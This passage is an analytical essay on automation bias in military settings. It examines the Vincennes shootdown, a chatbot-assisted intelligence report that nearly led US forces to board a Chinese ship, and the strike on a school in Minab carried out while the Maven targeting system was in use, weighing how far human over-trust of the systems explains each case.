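Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, contrast the Navy's preference for human judgement with the Army's preference for letting the Patriot run automatically. Navy training did teach sailors that IFF equipment could fail. But Kahn et al. also write that Aegis identified the airliner as civilian, which does not match the official investigation. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and the crew labelled this one an F-14.

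Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last one might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have determined the captain's decision. The aircraft had left an airfield that the Iranian military also used, was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings. The captain had known of it for about four minutes and had less than one minute for the final decision. Crowe's view supports time pressure as the main explanation.

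The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged that it was not a threat. But his decision was easier, because he was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

The large screens in front of the captain of the Vincennes could not show an aircraft's altitude in real time. Crowe recommended adding an indicator of whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and making vital information easier to pick out.

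In December 2024, another US cruiser, the Gettysburg, shot down an F/A-18 from a nearby US carrier. Investigators found that rushed training and failed equipment had contributed, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). A crew with those problems could make a fatal mistake however much or little it trusted its equipment.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported, citing four anonymous sources, that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because of a false intelligence report (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026).

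Feng (2026) relays CNN's account in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's cargo manifest. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a report, which wrongly described the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme and circulated within the military. Aircraft were in the air and personnel were preparing to board the ship when a closer review found the mistake.

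Many of the facts needed to judge the analyst's trust are unknown. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. This matters because, as The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes, older and cheaper chatbots are more prone to false results. It is also unclear what the analyst asked, whether the analyst compared the answer with the intercepts, and what prompted the review. The Straits Times attributes the mistake to the analyst, while Feng attributes it to the chatbot. If the intercepts were ambiguous, an analyst working without AI might have made the same mistake.

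Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That is right if the analyst could have checked the chatbot's reading against the intercepts but passed it on without doing so. A claim about nuclear weapons should have been checked, and an analyst writing a report probably had more time than a Patriot crew did. But the analyst may have had a deadline or too many intercepts to read. CNN also found that officials were pushing to bring AI into nearly every part of intelligence work, and someone who uses a tool because superiors expect it may not trust it much.

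The officers who prepared the boarding may have had no opinion of the chatbot, because they were working from an intelligence report. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who co-wrote the survey of air controllers, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their data. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

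Suppose analysts' reports are normally right 95% of the time, but only 80% of the time when they rest on an unchecked chatbot. Readers who can't tell which reports do will expect 95% accuracy from all of them, and so will overrate the chatbot's work without knowing they are relying on it. This would resemble swift trust, because the readers would be relying on the analyst's role. But there is no public evidence of what these officers knew or believed.

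Somebody caught the error in time. Public information can't establish whether that was a dependable safeguard or luck, because it doesn't include how many AI-assisted reports the military reviews or how many errors the reviewers miss. No resulting change to procedure has been publicly reported.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. It killed more than 150 people, mostly children, according to Keating. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps commanders analyse intelligence and choose targets. Keating writes that the likely cause was outdated data fed into the system, and that questions remain about Maven's role. The speed of the campaign may also have contributed.

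Outdated data could have led to the strike even if the software worked as designed. If a database still listed the school as a military site, Maven might have recommended it as a target, but so might a planner with a paper list. The people who approved the target would have over-trusted Maven itself if they assumed that it checked the age of its data and it did not. Keating, citing Bloomberg, writes that Palantir later upgraded Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before making recommendations. The upgrade suggests that the earlier version did too little checking, though a company can add a safeguard without having been at fault.

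US forces struck about 1,000 targets that day, or one every 86 seconds. In one eight-hour shift, 63 people could spend half an hour on each target. Planners may also have reviewed many targets long before the war, so the pace of the strikes does not show how long anyone spent reviewing the school. If reviewers had to keep up with that pace, they may have approved targets they had doubts about. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

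Proof that someone disregarded a warning would strengthen the case for over-trust, depending on who received it. An officer who read that the building was a school but believed Maven instead would have trusted the system too much, while one who never saw a warning, or had no authority to stop the strike, may not have trusted it at all.

Even proof that people approved targets mechanically would not show how much they trusted the system. Keating cites a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine on Lavender, an AI system that picked out suspected Hamas members in Gaza. According to the report, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's output, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. If they knew that figure, they may have been tolerating errors rather than over-trusting the system, like the cadets who were willing to work with less accurate AI.

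The outdated data and the pace of the strikes do not show whether Maven's reputation, or familiarity with it, influenced the people who approved the attack on the school. To establish that they trusted Maven too much, an inquiry would have to find out what they believed it had checked, how old the data were, whether anyone had warned them, and how long they had to review the target.
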